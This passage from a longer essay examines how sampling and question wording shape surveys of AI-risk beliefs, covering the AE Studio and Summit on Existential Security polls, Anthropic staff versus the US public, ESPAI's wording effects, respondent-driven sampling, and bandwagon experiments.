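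The result on AI risk is harder to explain away. A respondent who knew that the true average was 3.84 would have had to round it up to 4, which accounts for only 0.16 of the 0.59-point gap. Respondents may instead have been right about the movement, and the sample may have been unusual. AE Studio had sent alignment researchers, many of whom are effective altruists and presumably rate AI risk highly, to the other survey. If they make up a tenth of the movement and all of them would have answered 5, including them would raise the average to 3.96. They would have to make up half of the movement to raise it to 4.43.

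AE Studio noticed that members' predictions were closer to how large funders divide their money than to members' own answers. Perhaps people judge what their community thinks by its most visible parts, such as grants and prominent writers. One reader suspected that the most involved members would be more enthusiastic about AI safety. AE Studio found no significant difference between people who had been in the movement for different lengths of time, though it conceded that years of membership are a poor measure of involvement.

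Alignment researchers accurately predicted their field's research priorities, with evaluations and interpretability at the top, but they predicted their colleagues' expectations less accurately. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what people can, within five years, but thought their colleagues did. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI arrives than they expected their colleagues to be.

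The professor in the ESPAI dispute who thought the results didn't match colleagues' views was relying on an impression of a community. AE Studio's respondents had such impressions too, and their errors show that members can misjudge their peers' views even in a field they read about every day.

### The summit and its reading list

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small, invitation-only event for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. ESPAI's latest median, for a similar outcome, was 10%.

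To appear in these results, a person had to choose to work on existential risk, receive an invitation, accept it, answer the survey and consent to publication. If people with a particular view were only 1.5 times as likely as others to pass each of those five stages, they would be 7.6 times as likely to pass all five. A view held by 10% of a profession would then be held by 46% of the respondents. The organisers warned that their sample probably leaned towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserved dedicated work.

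One critic described the process as an echo chamber. The critic said the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with a certain cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by some of the cluster's most central figures, polled them, and then presented the results as agreement among leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

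The critic was referring particularly to the finding that 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the community to put more resources into work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a small group uses AI to seize lasting power. Several widely read memos had argued for this. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into work on takeover by misaligned AI, the danger the field is best known for.

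One of the organisers accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk, that talks and popular memos had stressed human takeover, and that some people had answered after reading those memos. But the organiser, without having the full data, thought it likely that many had answered before opening the memos or seeing the final agenda. Many would have thought about these questions long before, and disagreements over resources were part of the reason for the survey. The organisers highlighted particular memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of AI that obeys its owners then did very well, while some of the organisers' own picks ranked lower.

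The votes for those memos don't settle much, because attendees might have agreed with the memos already or might have just been persuaded by them. The timing of the responses matters more. If the organisers kept the time of each submission, they could compare people who answered before the memos went up with people who answered afterwards, though the comparison would be imperfect because early respondents may differ from late ones. The critic's explanation could account for the majority in favour of more work on human takeover only if the memos had won over at least 14 of the 43. That is possible among people who had been reading the same arguments for weeks, but it is a lot for a group of specialists.

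The invitations would have shaped the result even if every attendee had answered before reading anything. If the critic's 30% is literally a share of the people in the field, and 73% of that group want more work on human takeover, as 43 of the 59 did, then the share in the whole field could be anything from 22% to 92%, depending on what the other 70% think.

Another commenter said the organiser's reply had missed this point. The commenter named five groups that care about existential risk but disagree with one another, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, and people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An attendee judged that about two and a half of the five were decently represented at the summit. The commenter worried even more about the word "leaders", because each group has only a few original thinkers and an average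 over 59 attendees mixes them with many other people. The commenter thought it would be better to check whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus.

The summit's respondents differed widely on risk, with answers from 5% to 95%, but were much closer on timing. Half of them gave a date between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AGI, which the organisers defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Titotal argued that the field selects for people who expect AGI soon as well as people who worry about it, because those who think AGI is far off have less reason to make a career of AI safety.

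Selection on two beliefs can also distort the relationship between them. Suppose people enter the field only if they think AGI is close or very dangerous. Attendees who expect AGI late must then think it very dangerous, so late dates go with high risk among attendees even if the two beliefs are unrelated in the wider population. In the survey data, people who gave earlier dates tended to give somewhat higher risks, with a correlation of −0.25. This kind of selection may have hidden part of a stronger relationship among people who think about AI, but with 59 people, a correlation of −0.25 is hard to distinguish from zero.

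### Anthropic's staff and the American public

It is clear who belongs to a company. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with US adults in *The AI expectations gap*. They found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

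*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language summary, describes how Anthropic's staff and the US public were surveyed differently. Anthropic polled its staff over four days in August 2026 and received 1,334 responses from across all departments, which it did not weight. That month, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel that people sign up for, and weighted their answers to match the US population on characteristics such as age, education and income. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Including them would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

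These details cannot explain a 52-point gap, and neither can ordinary fluctuation, because the public's figure was 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September. That leaves the question of why the staff differ so much from the public.

Hiring probably explains part of it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. People who think AI will soon stall have little reason to apply. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that interviewers now ask candidates a blunt question about money, and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that employees are coming for the wrong reasons. If the question keeps out people who mainly want the money, it may also make employees' beliefs about AI more uniform.

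The staff may also know things the public doesn't. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes that staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release, while more of the public work in physical or service jobs. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the study, argues there that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its experience may show what others will see later. Sacher and his co-authors likewise attribute the gap mainly to different experiences of AI's abilities. They do not think the two groups hold different theories of the labour market.

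TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* offers a counterargument. If access to better models explained the gap, staff and public should disagree about what AI can do today, but about a quarter of each group thought that current AI could design, conduct and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, and their disagreement was about the future. This somewhat weakens the explanation that staff have access to unreleased models, but does much less to weaken the explanation that they have more experience in general. Someone who has watched several generations of models improve at close range could agree with the public about the present and still expect much faster progress.

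According to the same article, US workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, on average, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. Among Americans in technical jobs who regularly used AI, the figure was 40%. Comparing the staff only with this group closes 12 points of the 47-point gap, about a quarter. The rest could come from hiring, from access to unreleased models, or from working among colleagues who expect the same thing. Anthropic could begin to separate these causes by surveying new employees in their first week and again a year later. If recruits already held the same beliefs as existing staff when they arrived, working at the company could not have caused those beliefs.

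Anthropic also posted a shortened version of the survey on its website as a quiz and received 23,075 answers from people in 146 countries in 48 hours. That sample is 17 times the size of the staff poll, but it represents only visitors who chose to take the quiz.

### Can members recruit each other fairly?

Public health researchers regularly study groups that have no membership list, such as drug users. They often use snowball sampling, in which respondents recruit people they know. This over-represents people with many acquaintances, because more chains of contacts lead to them. In the 1990s the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn developed respondent-driven sampling, which records enough about the recruiting to correct for this.

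Researchers start with a few members of the group and give each one a small number of coupons, often three, to pass on to other members. Anyone who brings in a coupon answers the survey, reports how many members they know, and gets coupons to pass on. The numbers on the coupons show who recruited whom, and the limit on coupons stops a popular person from filling the sample with friends.

Once the chains are long enough, the chance of reaching a person is roughly proportional to how many members that person knows. Each answer therefore gets a weight of one divided by that number. If yᵢ is the answer of person i, and dᵢ is the number of members they know, then:

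estimated mean = Σ(yᵢ / dᵢ) ÷ Σ(1 / dᵢ)

Suppose each worried member of the forum knows 15 other members and each calm one knows 10. The 400 worried members then have 6,000 connections in total, as do the 600 calm ones, so the recruitment chains reach both groups equally often. In a sample of 100 worried and 100 calm members, the plain average is 17.5%. Weighting each member by one divided by the number of members they know gives the worried members a total weight of 100/15, or 6.7, and the calm ones 100/10, or 10. The worried members then make up 40% of the weighted sample, which matches their share of the forum, and the estimate is the correct 15%.

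The correction depends on several assumptions. Acquaintance must be mutual, and a path of contacts must connect every pair of members. Members must recruit at random from their contacts and accurately report how many they have. The sample must be small compared with the community, or the recruitment chains will run out of new people. The chains must also be long enough for the choice of starting members to stop mattering.

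Short recruitment chains are a particular problem when members mostly know others who agree with them. If nine in ten of each member's contacts share that member's view, and the researchers start with worried members, 90% of the first round of recruits will be worried. That share falls only to about 66% by the fifth round and 55% by the tenth, and approaches 50% after that. If no worried member knew a calm one, the share would stay at 100%, and no weighting could correct the bias.

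None of the AI surveys described so far meets these assumptions, and none was designed to. AE Studio asked people to pass its survey on, but anyone could open the public link, so there were no chains of recruits to follow. The summit's organisers worked from a guest list, Anthropic polled its own employees, and ESPAI's invitations went to published authors. Respondent-driven sampling might suit alignment researchers fairly well, since there is no complete register of them and many know each other. But chains that started at the summit might never reach the AI ethicists, or even all five groups the commenter listed. The method can also estimate only the average of the community it moves through. In the forum, it would recover the members' 15% average, not the 7.5% average of the people who work with AI.

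### Attendees, staff and experts

Much of the trouble with these surveys comes from the group the headline claims to describe. The results support the claims in the second column of the table, but the claims in the third column need evidence about people outside the sample.

| Survey | Claim the sample supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AE Studio, 2024 | Over 60% of the alignment researchers who answered a link on a forum supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development | Most alignment researchers support a pause |
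| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | Half of the 59 attendees who shared their answers put the risk at 25% or more | AI safety leaders, or experts, put the risk at 25% |
| Sacher and colleagues, 2026 | 91% of the Anthropic staff who answered expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | The people who understand AI best expect this |

A pattern found in very different samples can support a broader claim than an average from one of them. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong among Anthropic's staff and US workers. Anthropic's hiring can't easily explain a pattern that also appears among people who have never applied to work there.

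## How much do the questions shape the answers?

Even if every researcher on ESPAI's 2023 list had replied, the headline results would still have depended on how the organisers asked the questions. They assigned many of the wordings at random, so the groups who saw different wordings should have held much the same beliefs, and any large difference between their answers must come from the questions. For some predictions the answers differed by decades, but the median answer about human extinction hardly changed with the wording.

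### Dates that move by decades

The organisers define high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for the chance of reaching that point to be 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most other milestones used 50 years as the last date. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier wave, which the organisers kept so that the waves would stay comparable.)

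The two versions of the question should produce consistent answers. A researcher who sees a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked for the probability within 20 years, and "20 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50%. But the chance reached 50% after 17 years in the group that supplied dates, and after 34 years in the group that supplied probabilities. The organisers weighted the two groups equally and published a combined date of 2047.

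*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first wave, found this kind of effect in every prediction question and in the pilot studies. Earlier research on forecasting had also found it, but had not established which version of a question gives more accurate predictions. Combining the answers is a reasonable compromise, but there is no particular reason to expect the truth to lie between them.

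The published date also depends on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives only three points, so Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the 2022 wave's date, a large change for a single year but smaller than the gap between the two question formats. The trend still looks real, because both waves combined the formats in the same way. Even the group that gave later dates expected machine intelligence in 34 years, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 sample.

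Asking about occupations instead of tasks produced an even larger gap. "Full automation of labor" means that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Yet in the combined forecast, full automation did not reach a 50% chance until 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

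Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differ, but they list several differences between the questions. The question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations did not. This could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought disruption quite likely. For example, if they gave machine intelligence an 80% chance by 2116 without disruption, they would have to put the chance of a disruption that prevented it altogether at 37.5%.

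Respondents also reached the occupations question after estimating when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and naming an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. (The category they named most often was computing and mathematics, which includes their own jobs.) Thinking about a surgeon's working day may make automation seem harder than thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Some people may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, although they were told to consider only what was feasible.

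When people expect something to become more likely only slowly, a small change in their opinion can move the forecast date by decades. The forecast for full automation rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. A wording that lowered everyone's probabilities by ten points would delay the 50% date by about 20 years. The forecast for machine intelligence rises by about two points a year between 10% and 50%, so the same change would delay its date by only five years. The 69-year gap between the two 50% dates therefore doesn't mean that the two groups imagined completely different futures, and "experts expect full automation in 2116" is a poor summary of what they believe.

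### Four questions about extinction

ESPAI asked about extinction in two ways. One question had three versions, which the organisers assigned at random. Each asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the versions differed in the cause they named or the time they allowed. The other question, which went to nearly everyone, asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad.

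| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, from human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| The same, from future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

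The medians are close, and Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that this makes the finding robust. If the typical researcher sees at least a 5% chance within a century, they presumably see at least that much over all time.

The means are less consistent. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. But its mean was 3.2 points higher, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 wave showed the same pattern. Psychologists have often found that people judge a specific story more likely than the general event that includes it, perhaps because the story is easier to imagine.

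The "extremely bad" question has the opposite problem. It covers at least as many disasters as the first question and assumes that the machines exist, yet its mean is only a little over half as high. Respondents had to fit the good outcomes into the same 100%, which probably lowered their answers.

Round numbers help to explain why the medians moved so little. On the "extremely bad" question, 58% of respondents answered 5% or more and 38% answered 10% or more, so about a fifth were between 5% and just under 10%, most of them presumably at exactly 5%. The median would have stayed at 5% even if one respondent in 14 had switched from that group to 1%. Across the four questions, the share answering 10% or more varied from 38% to 51%, although three of the medians were identical.

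The extinction questions were also more alike than the questions about dates. Every version asked for a percentage, so a respondent with a vague sense that extinction was possible but unlikely could write 5% whichever version came up. ESPAI's results therefore show that answers about extinction remain similar when the description of the danger changes, but not whether they would if the scale changed. In another question, adding work on biased models to a list of examples of AI safety research had no detectable effect on how much priority respondents thought the field deserved.

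### One in twenty or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute changed the scale in surveys of the public that accompanied its 2022 tournament. It first asked 912 college graduates to give the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 as a percentage. Their median answer was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the specialists' 6%.

A follow-up survey gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median answer for extinction was 1 in 15 million, lower than 5% by a factor of 750,000.

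On the first scale, the typical respondent put the probability of extinction at 15,000 times that of the lightning death. On the second, the typical respondent put it at one-fiftieth. Most people probably had no stable estimate in mind and worked one out from whatever the form gave them.

The experiment added examples and switched from percentages to odds at the same time, so it cannot show how much each change contributed to the difference. Percentages encourage people to choose a whole number between 1 and 99, while an example about lightning encourages them to think in hundreds of thousands. A clearer test would randomly assign people to percentages or odds, with or without examples, and would include some common events among the examples, such as the 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands heads.

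Grace accepts that the result deserves attention but doubts that it undermines ESPAI. Someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so rounding doesn't easily explain an answer of 5%. Many researchers answered 10% or 50%, which are very unlikely to be attempts to express a tiny probability. The effect had also appeared only once, as far as Grace knew, and the lower answers were not necessarily more reliable. The people who had thought most about the subject did not give lower estimates, though they had presumably come across other unlikely events.

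These are good arguments against the idea that researchers typed 5% when they believed something much smaller, but weaker ones against the possibility that many had no definite belief. Grace and colleagues concede that a similar effect might apply to their respondents to some extent, though training in mathematics might reduce it. None of their 2023 extinction questions asked for odds, so the size of the effect is unknown. If asking for odds lowered researchers' answers by a factor of 750, a thousandth of the factor for the public, their 5% would become 1 in 15,000.

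Answers can also depend on whether a question offers verbal options or asks for a percentage. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated from one survey that 66% of US adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". When it later asked for a percentage chance by 2100, the median was 15% and the mean 26%, according to *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*. Unless opinions changed between the surveys, at least 16% of adults would both call extinction "not at all likely" and give it a chance of 15% or more. A newspaper could report from the first survey that most Americans dismiss the danger, or from the second that half of them put it at 15% or higher.

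### Three versions of 2030

LEAP, the institute's expert panel, gave its members three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves about half for moderate. The institute at first misreported the 23% as a probability.

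Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted that error, also objected to the scenario descriptions. In the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard pointed out that forecasters on the site Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no lower option, and the label "slow" may have made their view seem unreasonable.

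One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said that the wording "best matching" dealt with this, because a future slower than the slow scenario would still match it best, and panelists could understand that. The author added that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and that people disagreed about where AI already stood, with some thinking the slow scenario had already happened. But the author agreed that published results should include the words "best matching", and stressed that LEAP asks many other kinds of question.

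This reply explains what the answers mean, but not whether a different set of scenarios would have changed them. If the institute had called its slow scenario "moderate" and added a slower one, some panelists might have moved towards the new middle. Finding out would require an experiment. ESPAI's organisers would not have known about the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations if they had asked only one of the questions.

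Titotal worked out how far a prediction about the panel could differ from a belief about AI. Imagine an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and a panel that is slightly biased towards seeing rapid progress. The expert expects the panel to pick "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

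So this expert should answer 36% to a question about the panel's verdict and 23% to a question about AI.

LEAP's question was different again, because it asked for a share of panelists. In titotal's example, the expert expects 49 of 57 panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 13 if it isn't. LEAP scored forecasts by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the average of the two numbers, weighted by their probabilities. That is about 21 panelists, or 37% (titotal's post has 35%, apparently a slip). If LEAP had used absolute error, the best answer would have been 13 panelists, or 23%, because that is the more likely of the two results.

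Few people would do this calculation during a survey, especially when the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question about AI instead. If some panelists predicted votes and others gave probabilities, the 23% averages answers to different questions, and correcting the report's wording cannot separate them.

The institute asked panelists to predict the panel's votes because those votes can be counted, even though people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true. The institute can therefore score the predictions and reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob how the rest of the panel will vote can still produce a useful forecast. Karger also complained that critics were focusing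 on one question, when each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

Titotal agreed that the criticism did not invalidate the report as a whole. But a single question about the panel cannot separate a respondent's views on AI from their views on the panelists. Someone who gives a 50% chance that the panel picks "rapid" may trust the panel completely and think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panelists choose at random. Titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a separate question that the institute can score. This would have made the survey slightly longer, but it would have produced the probabilities that most readers thought the survey was reporting.

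### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a study from University College London, used an open question instead of asking for probabilities. In the summer of 2024, the team asked people who had written AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 people in the final dataset, 3,718 wrote an answer. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

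AI Impacts gives this survey's response rate as 4%, but the UCL team gives 7.6%. Both figures are based on 99,516 invitations. The UCL team's figure counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 people finished it (5.3% of those invited), and the researchers analysed answers from 4,260 (4.3%). The fairest comparison with ESPAI is probably the share of invited people who finished, which was 5.3% for UCL and about 14% for ESPAI, where respondents were paid.

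O'Donovan and colleagues argue that ESPAI's approach undermines the value of its findings. They say that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves no room for people who think about risk in other terms. Ananya Karanam, who coded most of the answers, writes that they were valuable for showing how the people closest to the technology see its risks, not for predicting anything.

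The complaint about hidden disagreement applies more to headlines about the median than to ESPAI itself, which publishes the spread of answers and emphasises how wide it is. Grace also defends asking for guesses that nobody can support with a proper model. Governments have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not they state it. People had also often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and even rough estimates from researchers can refute that.

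Open questions have a weakness too, because people answer with what comes to mind. Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in 2024 to list three things likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. In a YouGov poll the year before, which offered a list of threats, about 17% picked it. Fewer people chose climate change with a list (38%) than named it without one (58%), partly because people in the YouGov poll seem to have chosen fewer threats. That makes the higher figure for AI more striking. Perhaps people don't think of AI until someone mentions it, or they worry about looking silly if they bring it up.

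UCL's question also let respondents name only one worry. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and is certain that AI will spread misinformation could easily name misinformation. ESPAI's respondents seem to have thought this way. When asked how much concern various problems deserved over the next 30 years, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, more than any other problem on the list. The same sample gave extinction a median probability of 5%. The two surveys' results are therefore compatible, although people often present them as opposites.

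The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team put another 4.0% under "alignment and control", for worries about whether AI will do what humans want. Karanam acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure does not tell the full story because of this group. Smaller categories covered advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment. Together the five categories add up to 12%, about the same as malicious use, or somewhat less if some answers were counted in more than one category. Not all of these people were worried about extinction. But the team combined four kinds of bad use to reach a total of nearly 25%, and combining the fears about AI itself would have made them look less marginal too.

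The UCL question is better for finding out which problems researchers want addressed first, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

ESPAI's organisers have also run informal experiments on the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Respondents estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and some clicked a button for a range. Each then read one of eleven arguments that AI is dangerous, rated it, and answered the question again.

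Before anyone had read an argument, the mean answer was 24% and the median 11%. People who used the buttons gave substantially lower answers. Two of the buttons read "less than 1%" and "1–5%", while a text box accepts such answers without displaying them. Nathan Young, who ran the polls with a colleague from AI Impacts, suspected that people gave lower answers because these two buttons made them seem more acceptable.

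The arguments changed people's answers less than one might expect. In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same answer afterwards, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. With 500 respondents, roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance. Slider users moved more in both directions, perhaps only because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice.

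One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling. A reader objected that it may well be a convincing argument about music, so the ratings don't prove that people failed to understand it. Still, a high rating evidently did not mean that the argument had made someone more worried about extinction.

Adding counterarguments had a clearer effect. In the first poll, each argument for danger had objections listed below it, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept theirs the same. When the organisers removed the objections in later rounds, estimates rose overall. The organisers call the exercise small and scrappy and did not check it carefully for errors, but a split of 21 to 7 would rarely happen by chance.

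The least successful argument was that experts give extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* thought this was because many people had started above 5%, so they learned that the experts were less worried than they were. The commenter suggested repeating the test with named experts whose estimates are much higher or lower.

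## Do people change their answers when shown how others answered?

AI Impacts told members of the public what experts thought about extinction, but it showed everyone the same figure. To measure a feedback effect, an experimenter has to randomly assign people to see different figures and then compare their answers. Researchers have done this with policies, elections and hotel prices. People usually move towards the figure they see, but by very different amounts.

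### Why a member might write 12%

Informational influence and conformity are two possible reasons why the forum member who privately believes 5% writes 12% after seeing an average of 20%.

A third possibility is anchoring, in which a person's estimate moves towards a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. In *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) describe a classic 1974 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, and the number it landed on strongly affected people's guesses about African countries in the United Nations.

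The member might also react against the majority. Someone who thinks the other forum members have become irrational could answer 2% to pull the average down.

| Mechanism | What the member does | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Informational influence | Treats the other answers as evidence and changes their belief | They move further if the other respondents are well informed, and stand by the new answer in private when accuracy earns money |
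| Conformity | Keeps their belief but writes something closer to the group's answer | They move when peers will see their answer, but much less when nobody will |
| Anchoring | Drifts towards the number 20, whatever its source | They move just as far if the 20 comes from a wheel of fortune |
| Reaction against the majority | Moves away from the group's answer | More people move away from the chart than in a comparison group that answers twice without one |

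These tests are imperfect, since some people conform out of habit even when nobody is watching. Most experiments also include only one or two of the comparisons in the table, so they are better for measuring how much people change their answers than for explaining why.

### Does a majority feed on itself?

If seeing poll results led more people to join the majority, repeated polls could turn a small early lead into a consensus. Arnesen, Johannesson and colleagues tested for this effect in Norway in *Do Polls Influence Opinions?* (2017), after an American experiment had shown that people react to published support for a policy.

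The American experimenters asked 234 people how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum: reducing troop levels in Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements, and public financing of elections. After some unrelated questions, the experimenters showed them a figure for each policy's support among Americans, picked at random between 20% and 80%, and asked again. Going from the lowest figure to the highest raised people's answers by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. A more realistic change of 20 points in published support would raise them by 2.7 points.

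People without a firm opinion moved most. The results imply that someone who started at 50 would move by about 19 points across the full range, and someone who started at 0 or 100 would hardly move at all, though people at the ends of the scale can only move in one direction. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, which did not divide the parties. The effects for Afghanistan (6.3 points) and election financing (3.5 points) could each be due to chance. With only 234 participants, the differences between the issues could be due to chance too.

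In 2015, Arnesen and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in a series of steps. They asked members of a Norwegian panel whether the country should accept more Syrian refugees than it had planned to, and whether measles vaccination should be mandatory. At each step, they randomly divided 425 people into two groups. One group saw a pie chart of the answers from the previous step, and the other saw no chart. The first chart showed only the first 10 to 15 answers, because such a small poll was likely to be inaccurate.

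According to Arnesen's summary of the study, the first chart on refugees showed 40% in favour, although about six in ten respondents agreed overall. Of the people who saw that chart, 52% agreed, and of those who were then shown the 52% result, 61% agreed. The early error therefore shrank instead of growing. For each question, the answers of people who saw charts did not differ significantly from those of people who saw none.

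One could have predicted this from the American result. Suppose each extra point on a chart adds *b* points to the next group's average. An error of *e* points in the first chart then becomes *b* × *e* in the second and *b*² × *e* in the third. The error grows only if *b* is greater than 1. In the American experiment, *b* was about 0.135. At that rate, a chart that is 20 points too low would lower the next result by 2.7 points and the one after that by 0.4.

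The Norwegian experiment could easily have missed a shift of 2.7 points. With a little over 200 people in each group, a gap of up to nine points at any one step could be chance. The two studies are therefore compatible. Seeing a poll may well have moved the Norwegians slightly, but not enough to start a spiral.

Selection adds a new error to the survey every year, unlike a single bad chart. If the forum's average is five points too high because of who answers, and seeing last year's chart shifts answers by a fraction *b* of that chart's error, the total error settles at 5 ÷ (1 − *b*) points. With *b* at 0.135, that is 5.8 points, so feedback makes little difference. If *b* were 0.5, feedback would double the error from five points to ten.

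The Norwegian charts did change the spread of answers. People who saw one were 25% to 29% less likely to choose "neither agree nor disagree", so a chart can apparently make people more willing to take a side even when it barely moves the average. The average on the vaccination question had little room to rise, since people who saw no chart already scored 5.9 out of 7. Those who saw a chart learned that support was higher than they had thought, and a further analysis suggested that this made their own views slightly more favourable.

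### Votes that cost someone money

Survey answers have no real consequences, so people may give the answer that looks best whatever the chart shows. Farjam (2021), in *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, raised this objection to the Norwegian study and used votes with real consequences instead. In this experiment, 1,113 Americans voted on how to divide $1,200 among political organisations, with three options on each of four issues. On the environment, for example, they could choose Greenpeace, the National Wildlife Federation or the Heartland Institute, which denies climate change.

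When participants saw poll results before voting, the most popular option gained an extra 7% of the votes, and both other options lost votes. *Social information and bandwagon behaviour in voting* (Bischoff and Egbert, 2024) also found strong support for this "bandwagon effect" in an experiment with 418 people.

Unlike survey respondents, voters have a strategic reason to follow a poll. If their favourite has no chance, they may switch to a tolerable option that could win, without changing their opinion of either. That probably doesn't explain all of Farjam's result, because the effect was much the same under three voting systems, including one that gave every option representation. People also seemed to think before following the majority, since those who voted for the leading option after seeing a poll took longer to decide, according to the data description in *The bandwagon effect and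 less interest in election results* (Farjam, 2019).

People also respond to news that support is changing. *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour* (Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 3,011 Danish voters. Four groups each read an invented newspaper article about a new poll, which showed the Social Democrats up or down by five points, or the Conservatives up or down by two. A fifth group read no article. People who read that a party was gaining were more likely to say they would vote for it than those who read it was losing. When the results for both parties were combined, news of a gain also raised support compared with no article, while news of a loss had no clear effect.

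An annual survey produces the same kind of story. "Concern rises from 20% to 24%" might influence forum members more than "24%" alone would. But the Danish articles also included a graph and comments from a political scientist, so the poll figures may not have caused the whole effect.

### Movements that cancel out

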